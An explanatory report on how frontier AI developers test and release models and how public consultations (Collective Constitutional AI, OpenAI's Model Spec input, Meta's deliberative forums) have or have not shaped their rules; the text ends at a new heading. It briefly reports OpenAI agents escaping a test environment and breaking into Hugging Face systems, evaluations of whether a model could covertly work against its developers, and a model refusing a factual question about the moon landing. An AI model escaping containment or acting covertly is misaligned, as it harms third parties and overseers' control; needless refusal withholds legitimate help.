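# Public input into AI testing, release thresholds and release decisions

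## How AI systems are released and where the public can enter

Before an AI system reaches users, the company that built it decides what to test, how much risk to accept, what to rule out and who signs off. The developers of the most capable systems, including OpenAI and Anthropic, make these decisions largely under policies they wrote themselves. Public input means judgements from people outside the developer who take part as citizens, users or affected people, not as hired experts. According to *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025), most leading developers have begun to experiment with public input on company policies and model behaviour.

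A release decision is the choice to release a system, restrict it, delay it or withhold it. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes a release as the last of potentially hundreds of decisions, including which tests to run and which incidents to class as minor. People who have a say only at release therefore can't influence those earlier decisions.

### From training to access

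A developer first trains a model by fitting it to very large amounts of data and then adjusting its behaviour. OpenAI's post *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) divides the path to release into three stages. During research, staff train and test the model in sealed-off computing environments. During internal deployment, employees use it for practical work. External deployment makes it available to people and organisations outside the company. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage.

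Each company decides whether and when to train a model. For instance, Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'* reported on 1 December 2026 that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to strengthen security and alignment. Pretraining is the first and largest phase of training.

Internal deployment, the middle stage, is easy to overlook. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) observe in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that developers increasingly use highly capable models internally to automate AI research, with limited external oversight. A consultation about public release can therefore begin when the developer is already using the model.

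Alongside these stages, a system goes through pre-release evaluation, which tests what it can do and what harm it could cause. Some tests measure a skill, such as finding security flaws in software. In red teaming, people instead try to make the system fail or cause harm in order to find its weaknesses. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), or RSP, in-house specialists assess the risks, and the company brings in external parties for evaluations where it thinks this is appropriate.

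Staff then compare the results with the capability thresholds in the developer's safety framework, a published policy that ties dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. Anthropic's framework is the RSP. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two, High and Critical. OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches High until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. For a model that reaches Critical, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to deploy the model. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra had reached Critical for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them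 without a person guiding each step.

People often confuse capability thresholds with risk thresholds and red lines. A risk threshold, also called risk tolerance, is the highest probability of a harm of given severity that a developer or a society will accept. A red line is a capability, behaviour or use declared unacceptable whatever safeguards are in place. The difference matters for public input because a capability threshold only triggers more safety work, and somebody still has to decide when the risk is small enough. OpenAI's rule, which uses the word "sufficiently", leaves that decision to the company.

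Several bodies at OpenAI take part in release decisions. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that the Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, reviews one report on a model's capabilities and one on its safeguards, assesses the remaining risk and recommends whether the model is safe enough to deploy. Executives can approve or reject the recommendation. A board committee oversees the executives and can delay a major release until safety concerns are resolved, according to an update on the company's voluntary commitments (OpenAI, 2025). Under the looser wording of November 2026, determinations "may be" reviewed with the advisory group and overseen by the committee.

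All this could change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising the framework after its AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Three months before that report, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document explaining how its practices fit new legal requirements in California and the European Union, with the Preparedness Framework still as the foundation.

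At Anthropic, specialists draft a Risk Report, colleagues criticise it, and the company usually also seeks comments from trusted outsiders with relevant expertise. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, then make the final decision on the risk assessment and any resulting plans for development or deployment. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees, afterwards. The board and the trust must explicitly approve the report only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the dangers other developers' models already create. Every Risk Report must also explain whether the benefits justify the risks, which is a question of values that testing cannot settle.

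Other developers disclose less. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examines one framework that divides governance into "plan; evaluate and mitigate; and decide" and criticizes it for not making clear which bodies make the decisions.

After sign-off, access usually widens in steps, from employees to selected testers or customers and then to everyone. Different users may also get different versions. Anthropic, for example, uses access controls to exempt trusted users from some of its filters. A company can later restrict access to a model that it runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall copies of a model after publishing the weights, the numbers that make up the trained system.

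No step in this sequence reserves a decision for the public. Rosenbacke and colleagues conclude that at most laboratories an outsider can ask, warn or publish but cannot stop anything. Developers appeal to society in general terms. In its 30 November 2026 post *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI writes that "society must answer" the question of how far machine intelligence should exceed human intelligence. There it proposes shared standards among developers but no procedure for society to give its answer.

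### Three points of entry

The Collective Intelligence Project's *A Roadmap to Democratic AI* (March 2024) calls for public input into the evaluations that "determine whether an AI system gets released at all". It suggests that the public could help write test metrics, societal red lines for release, and internal guidelines such as responsible scaling policies (RSPs). The project is a grant-funded American nonprofit that has run consultations with OpenAI and Anthropic, so it has direct experience of public input and a stake in seeing more of it.

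Public input on test metrics changes what a developer tests for. A panel might ask the developer of a companion chatbot to test whether lonely users come to depend on it, and to decide in advance what score counts as failure. Red lines apply when the developer compares test results with its thresholds, because a model that crosses one should not be released, however good its safeguards are. Input on internal guidelines has the widest effect, because the same document governs thresholds, safeguards and sign-off for every later model.

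Ordinary risk management gives a reason for the public to enter this early. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) lists the usual stages of risk management as planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. During planning, before it has measured anything, an organisation chooses its criteria for acceptable risk, which kinds of impact to focus on and which outside parties to consult. If the public first gets involved when the results are in, it can dispute them but can no longer influence the criteria used to judge them.

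One weakness of early input is that the rules it helps to shape may not last. Anthropic published nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes the February 2026 version as a substantial rewrite. A panel that helped to draft a rule one year could find it gone the next, unless the developer had also promised to consult again before changing it.

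The Collective Intelligence Project says little about how a panel's view would become a test or a threshold. None of its three points of entry would have a member of the public present when a release is approved. The closest it comes is a separate suggestion that each laboratory have a permanent stakeholder council, with members chosen by some mix of broad sampling, self-selection and expertise. It also suggests "evaluation juries" that would determine, after release, a proportionate response to high-profile incidents. It concedes that public input is "necessary but not sufficient" for democratic control, which in its view also requires shared benefits and new institutions.

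### Who counts as the public

"The public" can refer to quite different people, and the choice affects what their answer is worth.

A representative sample is a group that organisers select, usually by lot, to resemble the population in age, sex, education and similar traits. It includes people who would never have volunteered. A deliberative poll surveys such a sample before and after its members read and discuss balanced material. A citizens' assembly is a randomly selected, demographically balanced body that hears evidence, deliberates and makes recommendations or decisions. In a collective dialogue, participants vote online on each other's short statements, and software finds those supported across groups. Organisers can run a collective dialogue with a representative sample or open it to anyone.

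Users know the product, but they have already chosen it, and they may want features that harm others. Affected groups are those who are harmed, such as voice actors whose voices a system can copy or hospitals exposed to AI-assisted cyberattacks. They often see a harm earlier and more precisely than a cross-section of the country would, but they cannot speak for the country as a whole.

Self-selected commenters are people who choose to respond to an open call. For example, Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Microsoft AI published a draft code of conduct for its models on 14 September 2026 and opened it to six weeks of public comment. An open call can bring in objections that the drafting team had not thought of. The number of comments on each side is a poor measure of public opinion, because organised interests have more time and motive to write than most people.

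Civil society organisations speak for members or for a cause. Unlike a panel of strangers, they have staff who can read a technical report and return to the matter a year later. Their input counts as public input when they speak on behalf of citizens or affected people, and as expert work when a developer engages them to run tests.

Developers, and sometimes reformers, blur this last distinction. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to the commentator Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will place a team of six inside the company for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Zvi welcomes the arrangement but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive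 had pledged. The assessors are there to find out whether a model could work covertly against its developers and whether anyone would notice, and they have no mandate to decide how much risk the public should accept.

The external reviewers of Anthropic's Risk Reports are not chosen to represent the public either. The company selects them for experience with dangerous-capability tests, candour and freedom from conflicts of interest, which are good qualities in an auditor. Even the Collective Intelligence Project's roadmap puts demographically representative red teaming and red teaming by medical professionals under one heading. Both may improve a test, but only demographically representative red teaming brings in the public.

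### How much power: the Democracy Levels

Participants can be perfectly representative and still have no power. Ovadya and colleagues devised the Democracy Levels to separate representativeness from power. The scale, modelled partly on the autonomy levels for self-driving cars, measures how far a "unilateral authority", here the developer, has handed a decision to a democratic process. A process counts as democratic if participants are in some sense equals at an essential stage. Their worked example covers rules on persuasion by AI, and the table applies the same levels to a release threshold.

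| Level | Role of the democratic process | Applied to a release threshold |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | None; the developer decides alone | Executives set the threshold |
| L1 | Informs: the developer calls the process when it likes and chooses the question | A panel recommends a threshold, and staff make of it what they wish |
| L2 | Specifies: the process produces a complete decision, which takes effect unless the developer amends or vetoes it under a procedure or criteria fixed beforehand | A panel writes the threshold, and the developer applies it or uses its veto |
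| L3 | Binds: the developer has no veto, provided the decision is feasible and within the panel's remit | The developer must apply the panel's threshold |
| L4 | Starts automatically: a condition agreed in advance triggers a binding process | Every plan to deploy a more capable model convenes a panel |
| L5 | Governs itself: public bodies with checks and balances decide when and how to hold such processes | Public bodies choose which releases need a panel and how it works |

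The step from L1 to L2 is larger than it looks. At L1 a developer can ignore an awkward recommendation or reinterpret it beyond recognition without explaining why. At L2 the developer must follow the panel's recommendation unless it actively objects on grounds it named in advance.

Ovadya and colleagues place the best-known company experiments at L1. These are Meta's Community Forums and Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI (in which a sample of Americans proposed principles for a chatbot). By the same definitions, the sign-off procedures at OpenAI and Anthropic are at L0. A company can be at several levels at once. Ovadya and colleagues imagine a developer that leaves its rules for model behaviour to an L4 process while its release decisions remain at L2.

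A higher level is not automatically better, because a poor process that becomes binding leads to a poor decision that nobody can correct. Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on whether individual posts stay up, reaches L4 for those rulings, yet Meta did not design it to represent anybody. The framework therefore pairs the levels with a quality check that covers the process itself (whether participants are representative, informed and able to deliberate), the developer's ability to bind itself, and outside trust.

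The framework does not settle which decisions deserve this treatment, which is a separate dispute. But Ovadya and colleagues find the moral case strongest where a decision harms or benefits third parties, where those people cannot reasonably opt out, and where the effects are large enough to justify the expense. They list safety thresholds for release as a plausible candidate. For example, a model with Astra's skills could affect people who were never customers, such as the owner of a hacked computer.

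Critics argue that governments should regulate and companies should get on with their business, or that consultation would slow development and give undemocratic states an advantage. The authors answer that developers are closer to the relevant facts than legislators and can move faster, and that democratic processes need not be slow if somebody invests in better ones. They give no example of a binding panel that kept pace with a model launch, so their claim about the speed of democratic processes is still unproven. Developers' closeness to the facts also has a drawback, because a developer that holds all the information can decide how much of it the panel sees.

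### A test of influence

The levels describe power granted in advance. Assessing whether public input made any difference requires looking at what happened afterwards, in five steps.

1. Someone asked the public.
2. The organisers published the result.
3. The developer answered it.
4. Something changed.
5. The change would not have happened otherwise.

The third step is an answer, meaning a reply to the actual recommendations, with reasons for those the developer rejects. The fourth is uptake, a documented change that a developer or government made in response to public input. The fifth applies when that change concerns whether or how a system was released, and the input is decisive if the release decision would have been different without it. Protest can skip the opening steps, since people may force a change that nobody invited them to discuss, but the last two still apply.

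Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that developers publish how many decisions they recorded, how many were challenged, how many changed after a challenge and how many they stopped. These figures would make the fourth step far easier to check, but they would not settle the fifth, because a decision can change after a challenge for some other reason. A dated plan from before the consultation, together with a record of other pressures toward the same change, would be better evidence. Rosenbacke and colleagues also warn against recording challenges after the fact, because such records show that somebody heard the dissent but not that it could have changed anything.

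A panel's level does not determine its result on the test. An advisory panel at L1 may change an executive's mind, and a binding panel at L3 may endorse what the company already planned to do.

A hypothetical developer, Harrow, plans in February to release an assistant in June that can copy any voice from a ten-second recording, in twelve languages. In March, Harrow presents the plan to 600 randomly selected adults. They recommend that the assistant copy a voice only with its owner's consent, and that Harrow delay the feature in three languages for which it has no working tool to detect fakes. Harrow publishes the result in April and accepts both recommendations in writing. In June, it releases the assistant with a consent check and without voice copying in those three languages.

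Both changes pass the first four steps. The consent check fails the fifth because a new law in May made such checks compulsory for every product of this kind, so Harrow would have had to add one anyway. No law applied to the three languages. Minutes from early March show that the executives knew about the engineers' worries about detection and had decided to launch regardless. They changed that decision only after the panel reported, and they gave its report as the reason. On that evidence, the panel's input on languages was decisive. An outsider could not have told the two changes apart without the February plan and the minutes, and a real developer could keep both documents private.

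## Consultations run by AI developers: how they work and what changed

Real consultations leave a less detailed record than Harrow's. The organisers usually publish who took part and what they said, and the developer may add a few sentences on what it did with the answers. Since 2023, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have each consulted about a thousand people or more, and in 2025 Meta and five other companies ran a smaller consultation together. All of these asked how a chatbot or an AI agent (a system that plans and carries out tasks for its user) should behave, but none asked whether a company should release one.

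The organisers relied mainly on collective dialogues and deliberative polls. OpenAI's largest exercise used neither method and asked people to rank sample answers.

### How a collective dialogue works

Anthropic ran its exercise on Polis, an open-source platform that governments, academics and news media have also used. The organisers begin with a few "seed" statements, which show newcomers what a usable statement looks like. Each participant reads statements one at a time and votes "agree", "disagree" or "pass". Participants can add statements of their own for others to vote on, but they cannot reply to one another.

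Polis next sorts the voters into groups. It treats the votes as a grid, with one row per participant and one column per statement. Principal components analysis finds the two directions in which the rows differ most and uses them to plot participants on a flat map, where people who voted alike appear close together. K-means clustering then assigns each person to the nearest of several group centres, moves each centre to the middle of its members, and repeats until the groups stop changing. Participants do not choose their groups, and the software does not use age, party or income.

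A plain count of votes would let the largest group choose everything. Polis therefore offers a cross-group score, which Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, call "group-aware consensus". For each group, the software takes the number of members who agreed with a statement, adds one, and divides by the number who voted on it plus two. It then multiplies the results. With two groups, A and B:

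score = (agree in A + 1)/(votes in A + 2) × (agree in B + 1)/(votes in B + 2)

The formula adds one to the number of agree votes and two to the total number of votes so that a few votes don't count as certainty. If only one member of a group has voted on a statement and that person agreed, the raw share is 100%, but the formula gives two thirds. If nobody in the group has voted, the formula gives one half.

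Suppose that 200 people vote on two statements, 160 of them in group A and 40 in group B.

| | Agree in A (of 160) | Agree in B (of 40) | Agree overall | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement 1 | 152 | 8 | 80% | 153/162 × 9/42 = 0.20 |
| Statement 2 | 112 | 28 | 70% | 113/162 × 29/42 = 0.48 |

Statement 1 has ten percentage points more support overall, but only a fifth of group B agreed with it. Statement 2 had 70% agreement in each group, and its score is more than twice as high, so it ranks above Statement 1.

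Group B has a quarter as many voters as group A and the same weight in the product. This is meant to give a minority something close to a veto, but it also gives people a reason to manufacture a minority. In a consultation open to anyone, forty people who agreed beforehand to vote alike might be clustered into their own group and block whatever they disliked. Recruiting the participants, as Anthropic did, makes that harder. The score also protects only minorities large and united enough for the clustering to detect, so blind users scattered across both groups would have no veto.

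Scores from different consultations are hard to compare, because every additional group multiplies the result by another number below one. A statement with 80% support in every group scores about 0.64 with two groups and 0.41 with four.

### Collective Constitutional AI

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a "constitution", a written list of principles. In the method it developed in 2022 and 2023, a model produces pairs of responses, an AI system picks the one that better fits a principle, and those choices guide further training. The Collective Intelligence Project's *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI* explains that the organisers chose this method because written principles let the public both shape a model's rules and understand them. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) similarly contrasts this method with the older practice of training on the preferences of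 paid raters, whose individual choices outsiders cannot easily read or debate.

In 2023 the Collective Intelligence Project and Anthropic asked 1,002 American adults to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!", according to Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023). The sample resembled the adult population in age, gender, income and geography, but the organisers could not balance it by race because they depended on a survey company's demographic tools. They also screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI, after a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. This was understandable, but it excluded people whom chatbots might still affect.

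Participants could add a statement only after voting on 30 existing ones, or on all of them if there were fewer than 30. They cast 38,252 votes and contributed 1,127 statements, of which moderators kept 275. The moderators discarded duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks and statements they considered irrelevant, but reworded statements when that made them usable. They considered "The AI should report illegal activity" irrelevant because the model had no means of reporting anything.

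The clustering found two groups, one nearly twice the size of the other. To decide how much agreement was enough, the researchers counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's existing constitution and accepted the highest-scoring public statements until these also contained 95 ideas, which set the cut-off at a score of 0.723. They reasoned that a document of similar length and density was less likely to disrupt a training process designed for the original.

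This standard is demanding. With two groups, a statement equally popular in both needs about 85% agreement in each to pass, and no statement can pass with less than 72% in either. Anthropic based the standard on the length of its own constitution, so less popular statements would have qualified if that document had been longer.

Most participants agreed with one another. On an index running from 0 for unanimity to 1 for an even split, the median statement scored 0.25. If nobody passed on a statement, that score means about seven people took one side for every one who took the other. The subject probably contributed to this agreement, since few people object to a principle such as "AI should be respectful". A question about how much danger to accept in exchange for a useful product might divide participants much more.

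About half the concepts in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and it more often described what a model should do than what it should avoid. The researchers reworded each statement as an instruction, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". They then trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same.

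The two models were about equally capable. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, the public model scored 72.3% and the standard model 72.4%. On school mathematics, they scored 85.6% and 85.2%. On a benchmark that tests whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question doesn't give enough information to answer it, the public model showed less bias on all nine social dimensions. The improvement was comparatively large for disability.

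Human raters saw no significant difference in helpfulness between the two models. On a second rating, the standard model scored 22 Elo points higher, which corresponds to winning about 53 of every 100 comparisons. The paper calls this rating "harmlessness" in its text but "harmfulness" in its table, so it is unclear which model did slightly better.

On political questions, the public model matched Americans' opinions two to three percentage points less closely than the standard model did, across the political spectrum from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because the public model more often declined to give an opinion, in line with the public's wish for impartiality. It was more forthcoming on factual controversies. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the scientific evidence, while the standard model refused to answer.

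These results are good evidence that rules from the public need not make a product worse, but weaker evidence that the public got the model it asked for. Huang and colleagues had no direct way to measure whether either model followed its constitution, and they note that other researchers have criticised bias benchmarks like the one they used. They also accepted each principle separately and left the model to deal with conflicts between them, so the process did not establish what the public would want when, for example, a chatbot cannot be both candid and kind.

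*Alignment as Jurisprudence* raises a different concern, that the process amounts to a kind of majority rule in which the principles of most participants govern everyone. The cross-group score partly addresses this, since a statement also needed support from the smaller group, but it doesn't help people in either group who disagreed with the consensus.

### How much of it reached Claude

Anthropic released the Claude 3 family of models on 4 March 2024. Later that month, the Collective Intelligence Project wrote that the new Claude "was based on the constitution we created". If that were right, a thousand Americans would have written the rules for a leading chatbot.

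Anthropic reports in *The Claude 3 Model Family* (2024) that most of the principles in Claude's constitution were the same as those it had published in May 2023, before the public consultation. It says the consultation led it to add one principle, which instructs Claude to be understanding of and accessible to people with disabilities, and that this principle lowered the model's stereotype bias.

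Anthropic's version deserves more weight because the company trained the model and had no obvious motive to play down public involvement that reflected well on it. The phrase "the majority" leaves room for other changes, but the company attributes only one to the public. The Collective Intelligence Project may have confused the product with the research model. In its list of the previous year's work, it wrote that the exercise trained "Anthropic's Claude model" on the public's constitution. That is a fair description of the experiment but, on the available evidence, it is wrong as a description of Claude 3.

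Adopting one principle still counts as uptake, and there is some reason to think Anthropic would not have added it otherwise. Its earlier constitution discouraged discrimination but did not focus specifically on accessibility, and disability was where the public model had improved most noticeably. The principle changed how Claude 3 was supposed to respond to people, but nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that it changed when the company released the model or who could use it.

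According to *Anthropic Unveils New Constitution for Claude Emphasizing Understanding Over Rule Following*, Anthropic has moved away from its 2023 constitution towards one that explains its reasoning and asks Claude to use judgement. Anthropic's *Claude new constitution* describes the new document as the final authority on how the company wants Claude to behave, and says it was published partly so that people could give useful feedback. Commenting on a finished text is a smaller role than that of the 1,002 participants, who supplied the text themselves.

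### OpenAI's grants and the Model Spec

OpenAI began with its Democratic Inputs to AI programme, launched in 2023, which funded ten outside teams around the world to test ways of gathering public views on how AI should behave. Their methods ranged from deliberative polling to red teaming by communities. The teams had an advisory role, and OpenAI did not commit to handing over any decision.

OpenAI's later consultations centred on its Model Spec, except for a 2023 exercise in which Americans ranked AI risks, which bears on testing. The Model Spec is a public document that sets out how the company wants its models to behave, including which instructions they should follow when instructions conflict. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (February 2025), OpenAI reported pilot studies with about 1,000 people and said these had informed some of its changes.

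A fuller exercise followed in August. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes how the company recruited about 1,000 people who could read English, living in 19 countries, with roughly a third in the United States. Each participant saw between five and twenty requests on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained their choices. OpenAI did not ask them to read the Model Spec.

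To compare these rankings with its existing rules, OpenAI had an AI model read the Spec and rank the same answers. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Most disagreements were about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure is less impressive than it looks. OpenAI describes the participants' judgements as pairwise preferences, and if the figure counts pairs of answers, random guessing would have scored 50%. The company also acknowledges that the ranking model had previously trained on human preference data, which probably influenced how it interpreted the Spec. Some of the agreement may therefore reflect that training rather than the Spec's content.

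OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. In one, an AI model looked for patterns in the disagreements, drafted amendments and tested whether they brought the rankings closer to the participants' own. In the other, a researcher read the responses and wrote the amendments, and an AI model then checked whether participants' explanations supported them. The researcher noticed things the automated method missed, such as the importance participants placed on recognising indirect signs of suicidal intent, but the automated method could handle far more responses.

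Staff then reviewed the proposals internally, weighing them against safety policy, practical constraints and product changes already under way. Two AI vendors' summaries, OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) and LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), agree on the main outcomes. OpenAI accepted a clarification on political persuasion. The earlier text allowed "general persuasive political content" if it did not exploit the characteristics of a particular person or group. The new text allows political content written for a broad or unspecified audience, with the same restriction, and clarifies that the rule applies to any topic, politician or party.

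OpenAI turned down one popular request and postponed another. Many participants wanted the models to write political content tailored to particular audiences, but OpenAI refused because of the risk of large-scale, individualised political targeting. A large share also supported erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI said this fitted its existing intentions but needed more research and product work before the company could offer it responsibly.

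In both cases the public wanted looser rules than the company was ready to adopt. Public input may therefore not make developers more careful, although people who campaign for it often expect it to. OpenAI cautions that participants judged each example in isolation and did not, for instance, weigh erotica against children's safety or the risk of emotional reliance on a chatbot. That is a fair criticism of the answers, but OpenAI designed the exercise, and a better one would have explained those risks to participants before asking what they wanted.

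OpenAI did better than most on the third step of the test of influence because it explained why it had declined popular proposals. It is much harder to establish that it met the fifth step. The political clarification was, by OpenAI's definition, consistent with principles it already held, and the company was considering other changes at the same time. OpenAI also did not ask the participants whether its final proposals reflected their views.

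In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026), OpenAI says it has made many changes in response to feedback forms, public criticism and "deliberate efforts to gather democratic inputs", but it still does not say which of these led to which change. Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change to the Model Spec, and a broad group of staff from different departments approves the final text.

The public also has the least influence over the rules with the highest stakes. OpenAI warned in 2025 that it would be less likely to accept changes to rules higher in the Spec's hierarchy. The March 2026 post explains that the rules users and customers cannot override are mostly prohibitions, including those against behaviour that could contribute to catastrophe. There are sensible reasons not to change such rules on the basis of a quick survey, but as a result participants had most say over matters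 such as tone and political content.

### Deliberative polls at Meta and across the industry

A deliberative poll addresses the problem of people judging examples in isolation. It surveys participants twice. Between the surveys, they receive briefing materials with arguments from several sides, discuss them in small groups, and question a panel of experts who disagree with one another. The second set of answers is the main result, and the difference between the two sets shows how far the information and discussion changed participants' minds.

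This format gives participants more time to think than a collective dialogue does, but less control over the agenda. They can change their view of a proposal after hearing its drawbacks, but they still choose among proposals written by others.

Meta calls its polls Community Forums. It held its first on generative AI in October 2023 with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab and the Behavioural Insights Team, a research consultancy. Meta's *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (2024) reports over 1,500 participants in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. They attended two online sessions, one on how chatbots should offer guidance and advice and one on how chatbots should interact with people. Kris Rose, Meta's head of governance insights, told Democracy Technologies that as far as he knew, no company had used this particular consultation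 model before.

Stanford published the findings in April 2024 in Chang, Ciesla and colleagues' *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*. Meta said it wanted other companies, researchers and governments to benefit from the findings too, and that public feedback would complement the advice it already received from experts. A year after the first poll, Meta and Stanford held another, on AI agents. One of its two questions was "how should AI agents provide proactive, personalized experiences for users?", according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*. In Tech Policy Press' supportive overview, *Let the Public Govern AI*, a recurring theme of these forums is that people accept many uses of chatbots provided that they are properly informed.

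The method spread beyond a single company in November 2025, when Cohere, DoorDash, Microsoft, Oracle and PayPal joined Meta in an Industry-Wide Forum on AI agents. Stanford ran the forum with 503 people in the United States and India. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were not partners. Outside organisations, including the Collective Intelligence Project and the Center for Democracy and Technology, checked the briefing materials for balance and accuracy, and some supplied experts for the live sessions.

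Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants were comfortable with agents doing low-risk tasks and wary of their use in medicine and finance. They became more open to these riskier uses if the agent protected privacy and left the user in control, for example by asking for approval before it completed an action. Participants also preferred an agent that asked about their cultural norms to one that guessed. If each country supplied about half the sample, a percentage for either one has a margin of error of roughly six points, which is precise enough to show broad preferences like these but not small differences between the two countries.

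It is much harder to find out what the companies did next. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026), updated four months after the event, summarises the findings and calls public consultation "an important step", but names no product or policy that Meta changed as a result. Stanford's announcement names none either. In that announcement, Cohere's chief AI officer, Joelle Pineau, said that the findings "underscore the importance of our key focus areas". The forum passes the first two steps of the test, but the companies' public statements do not show that it passed the third or fourth. Product teams may have made changes that the companies have not disclosed. Stanford planned another forum for later in 2026, with more companies.

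### Rules for behaviour and decisions on release

OpenAI does not require a model to follow its Model Spec fully before release, so a model can launch even if it breaks behaviour rules that the public helped to write. In a March 2026 post, OpenAI acknowledges that its current models do not fully reflect the Spec and that training may lag behind changes to the text. It also treats the Spec as separate from its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. The August 2025 consultation covered only the Spec.

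Anthropic's format left even less room for views on testing and release. The researchers had to fit every statement into the phrase "Choose the response that...". If a participant had written that Anthropic should not release the chatbot until independent experts had tested it, the statement would have given the model no basis for preferring one response to another. The moderators would presumably have removed it, as they removed the statement about reporting crimes.

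Agents also raise a problem of timing. The Collective Intelligence Project writes in *Frontier AI Agents with collective input*, a post about its part in the multi-company forum, that "deployment is happening right now" and that companies are in effect already making the decisions under debate. Participants could still influence the design of later agents, but they had no opportunity to ask for the first ones to be delayed.

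### The charge of token participation

Some critics doubt that companies intend these exercises to share power. In *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, Cohen and Suzor (2024) argue that technology companies have adopted the language of democracy to gain legitimacy as criticism grows. The company decides who takes part, what they discuss and which recommendations are feasible. Cohen and Suzor draw on Sherry Arnstein's 1969 analysis of citizen participation to warn that powerful organisations can use consultation to claim they considered every side while leaving things as they were.

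Cohen and Suzor are also suspicious of consensus. An orderly search for agreement can hide that some participants lost, especially when participants differ in confidence or in how comfortable they are with formal discussion. The design of two of the exercises above is open to this objection. Anthropic's cut-off removed statements that divided the groups, and OpenAI concentrated on preferences that participants shared. Both choices make it easier to write a single set of rules, but they leave out the disputes on which a developer might most need to hear from the public.

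Groves and colleagues (2023) used interviews to study public participation in commercial AI labs. According to Cohen and Suzor's summary of the findings, the labs tended towards "narrowly scoped, rapid input consultations" and seldom involved the public early on, when staff were defining the problem and setting the agenda. The obstacles included short deadlines, limited resources and uncertainty about how people would use a general-purpose system. Ordinary obstacles like these can lead a company to run a token consultation without intending to deceive anyone. The interviews show what labs do by default, when nobody makes a special effort, but they came before most of the exercises described here, so they cannot show whether Anthropic, OpenAI or Meta did better.

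A related criticism is that consultations are disguised market research. The wording of some questions supports this. Asking how agents should provide "proactive, personalized experiences" assumes that they should. Meta's guiding questions for the 2025 forum included where users see the most value in AI agents, and the answer would also be useful for product development. The criticism fits Anthropic's exercise less well, because participants wrote their own rules, and some of those rules called for qualities that would not obviously make a chatbot more popular, such as impartiality.

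The organisers reply that they did several things a market researcher normally would not. Stanford analysed Meta's first poll on generative AI and published the results, and outside groups vetted the materials for the 2025 forum. Huang and colleagues released their participants' anonymised votes and the code they used to select principles, so that critics could check their choices. OpenAI also published its dataset. James Fishkin, who directs the Stanford lab, argues that involving the public builds trust and helps ensure that AI agents "align with societal values". A sceptic would answer that a company seeking legitimacy wants to win that trust. Whether the company deserves it depends on what it does with the results.

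The Collective Intelligence Project makes a more modest defence. It has never claimed that public input is enough, and it treats the early exercises as experiments on the way to institutions that can, by 2030, "actually compel action based on the public interest". On this view, it would be unfair to condemn a first experiment for lacking the authority of a citizens' assembly that makes binding decisions. This defence was persuasive in 2023, when hardly anybody had tried these methods on an AI model, but it becomes less persuasive each time a company repeats the exercise without giving participants more power.

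The evidence supports part of the critics' case. Public input did lead to a new principle for Claude, and OpenAI credits it with changes to the Model Spec. But every consultation was advisory, the organisers chose the subjects, and the company alone decided what to accept. A company that wanted only publicity could run a consultation in the same way as an honest one. It would help to tell them apart if the company promised beforehand to answer each recommendation by a fixed date and to publish what it changed.

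Cohen and Suzor would go further and give people outside the company the means to challenge decisions that it never offered for discussion. They argue that this requires affected people to be able to organise, power within the governance of AI companies to be divided, and the public to have information from sources besides the developer. A panel that meets for a weekend at a company's invitation is unlikely to create any of these conditions itself.

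## Public input into what is tested and who tests it

A rule about how a chatbot should behave affects its release only if someone tests for the behaviour and a bad result has consequences. Members of the public can contribute to testing by naming the harms that worry them, writing test questions, scoring the answers, or trying to make a system fail.

### From a concern to a pass mark

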